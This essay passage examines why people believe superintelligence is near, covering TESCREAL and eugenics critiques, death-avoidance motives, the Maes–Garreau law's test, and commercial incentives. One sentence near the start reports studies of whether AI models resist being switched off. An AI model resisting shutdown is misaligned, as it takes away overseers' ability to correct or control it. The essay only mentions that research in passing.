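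He also challenged the idea on its merits. Stephen Hawking, he said, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee power over a less intelligent creature. He also noted that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in 1932. Yet people put millions of cats into carriers every year, using hands, doors and food as well as words. And in 1934, hunters killed about 57,000 emus in six months for a bounty. Both cases support the narrower point that intelligence needs some means of acting, which an AI on a server has to get from people.

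Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who calculated, before the first atomic test, that the bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. He thought AI risk was more like string theory, fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". That was largely true in 2016, but researchers have since measured how much AI speeds up AI research and tested whether models resist being switched off. The results are disputed, but they are the kind of evidence he said the subject lacked.

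### "TESCREAL" and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the explanation in the movement's intellectual history. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread humanity and its descendants through space. The rationalist movement formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their theory as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

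In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes persist among people who want to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. TIME reports that Gebru's institute also studies the industry's poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. Gebru thinks talk of sentient machines helps hide these workers.

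Part of the evidence is solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. In 1996, Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. When the message resurfaced in 2023, he apologised, called it disgusting and said it didn't represent his views. Some critics thought he hadn't clearly withdrawn the claim about intelligence.

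The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that the descendants of human intelligence should spread to the stars. An outsider may need to be told about these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice what Republicans and Democrats have in common before what divides them.

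Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks that much of the dispute is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within 30 years, whatever their philosophy. Globaia's guide similarly concedes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

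A theory's origins are also weak evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and all three supported eugenics. Scientists still use correlation, because anyone can check that it works. Good's argument about a machine that designs better machines contains no claim about race or heredity.

The history does give readers reason to be suspicious of one premise, that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Eugenicists wanted to rank people by an inherited quality they called intelligence, and Urban's line from the village idiot to Einstein makes a similar ranking look natural. The reasons for doubting that line don't depend on its origins, but someone who knows the history is less likely to accept it without thinking. Gebru and Torres also want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly,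 and that advice doesn't depend on the history either.

### Escape from death and other limits

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley's leaders. He argues that it appeals to them because it treats every human problem as a technical one, fits the industry's need for endless growth, and above all promises escape from every limit, including death.

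Kurzweil is the clearest example. He has taken large numbers of dietary supplements to stay alive until medicine improves, and he has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day re-create his father. He is open about these wishes, and they very likely affect how he reads the evidence.

But the wish to avoid death also motivates cancer research, and nobody thinks worse of a drug trial because its researchers want to live longer. The wish also doesn't explain why some people expect superintelligence to kill them. Becker's explanation best fits the parts of the case where hope could change the answer, such as the date when superintelligence will arrive, so it can be tested.

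### Whether forecasters place AGI within their own lifetimes

In 2007, Kevin Kelly proposed and named the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict that a life-saving technology will arrive around the time they expect to die. Kurzweil fits it well. He was born in 1948 and will turn 81 in 2029. When he published *The Singularity Is Near*, an American man of his generation could expect to live to about that age. But a single good example is easy to find, so the claim needs to be tested on a sample of predictions.

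Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that date with the predicted one. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the predictions had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after. They concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

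This counts against the precise version of the theory, but it is less informative about a looser version, in which people prefer a date they will live to see. A 40-year-old who predicts AGI in 20 years expects to benefit from it, but that prediction falls far outside the five-year band. Researchers could test the looser version by checking whether older forecasters expect shorter waits than younger ones with the same expertise. The predictions in the sample are also not fully independent, because the database includes several people more than once.

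Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters expected AI in 15 to 25 years. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a person's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but that result came from an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how each person arrived at a prediction for one showing who was an expert.

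When Armstrong divided the forecasters by occupation, he found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but a forecaster's occupation seems to matter more than when they will die, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. Some recent forecasts are easier to check because their dates are close. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's statement that his "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

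### Commercial interest

AI companies gain directly if people believe that superintelligence is near. DAIR mocks executives who promise utopia for the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars, a sum that Altman reportedly wanted to raise for chips and data centres. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch that used the idea of an intelligence explosion to persuade investors to invest now. It predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

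Money can also affect definitions. OpenAI's charter, as Globaia quotes it, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Under an agreement from October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and an independent panel would have to verify any announcement that it had. The companies probably would not have needed a panel if the term had a fixed meaning and nobody stood to gain from using it.

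Commercial interest explains the timing and tone of company statements much better than it explains the idea, since Good, Vinge and the Extropians made the argument when there was no money in it. Nor does it easily explain why companies warn that their product may kill everyone, which most industries don't do. Critics reply that such a warning makes the product sound powerful, and that large companies can afford regulations that would ruin small ones. Those motives may explain warnings from some executives, but not from employees who give up their shares in order to speak.

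### What a motive can show

The Deep Dish, a newsletter by a former believer in AI doom who now thinks it silly, complains that fellow sceptics rely on "Bulverisms". C. S. Lewis invented the word for explaining why someone holds a mistaken belief without first showing that it is mistaken. All four explanations can be used this way. Someone who wants superintelligence because they fear death, miss religion and own shares in OpenAI could still be right that it is coming.

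A motive does matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would announce that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought it 20% likely that AGI was near should raise that estimate only to about 27% after the announcement. If the executive would make the announcement in either case, the listener shouldn't change the estimate at all.

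Readers can check the steps of an argument for themselves, so motive matters most when they have no way to check, as with the material Anthropic withheld from METR's published findings or the productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported for their own work. It also matters when an author has chosen the evidence, as Urban did when he picked a survey average and a critic. Sceptics need the same scrutiny, since a programmer or professor may have good reasons to hope that no machine will ever do their job.

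Kurzweil's chart of milestones is an example. A reader who knows how much he wants to live to 2045 has a reason to examine the chart closely, and may then notice that someone could have drawn much the same line in any century. This would be a flaw in the chart even if Kurzweil didn't want to live that long.
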